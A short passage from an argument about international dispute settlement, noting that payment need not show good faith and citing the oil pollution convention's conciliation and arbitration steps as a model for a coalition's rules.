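Payment does not prove good faith, because a rich country might spend $67 million just to hold back a competitor for two weeks. The convention on oil pollution also guards against this by letting either side demand conciliation and then arbitration if negotiation fails. These cover whether the measures were lawful and how much compensation is due. A coalition could give every country the same right, including those that had refused its rules.
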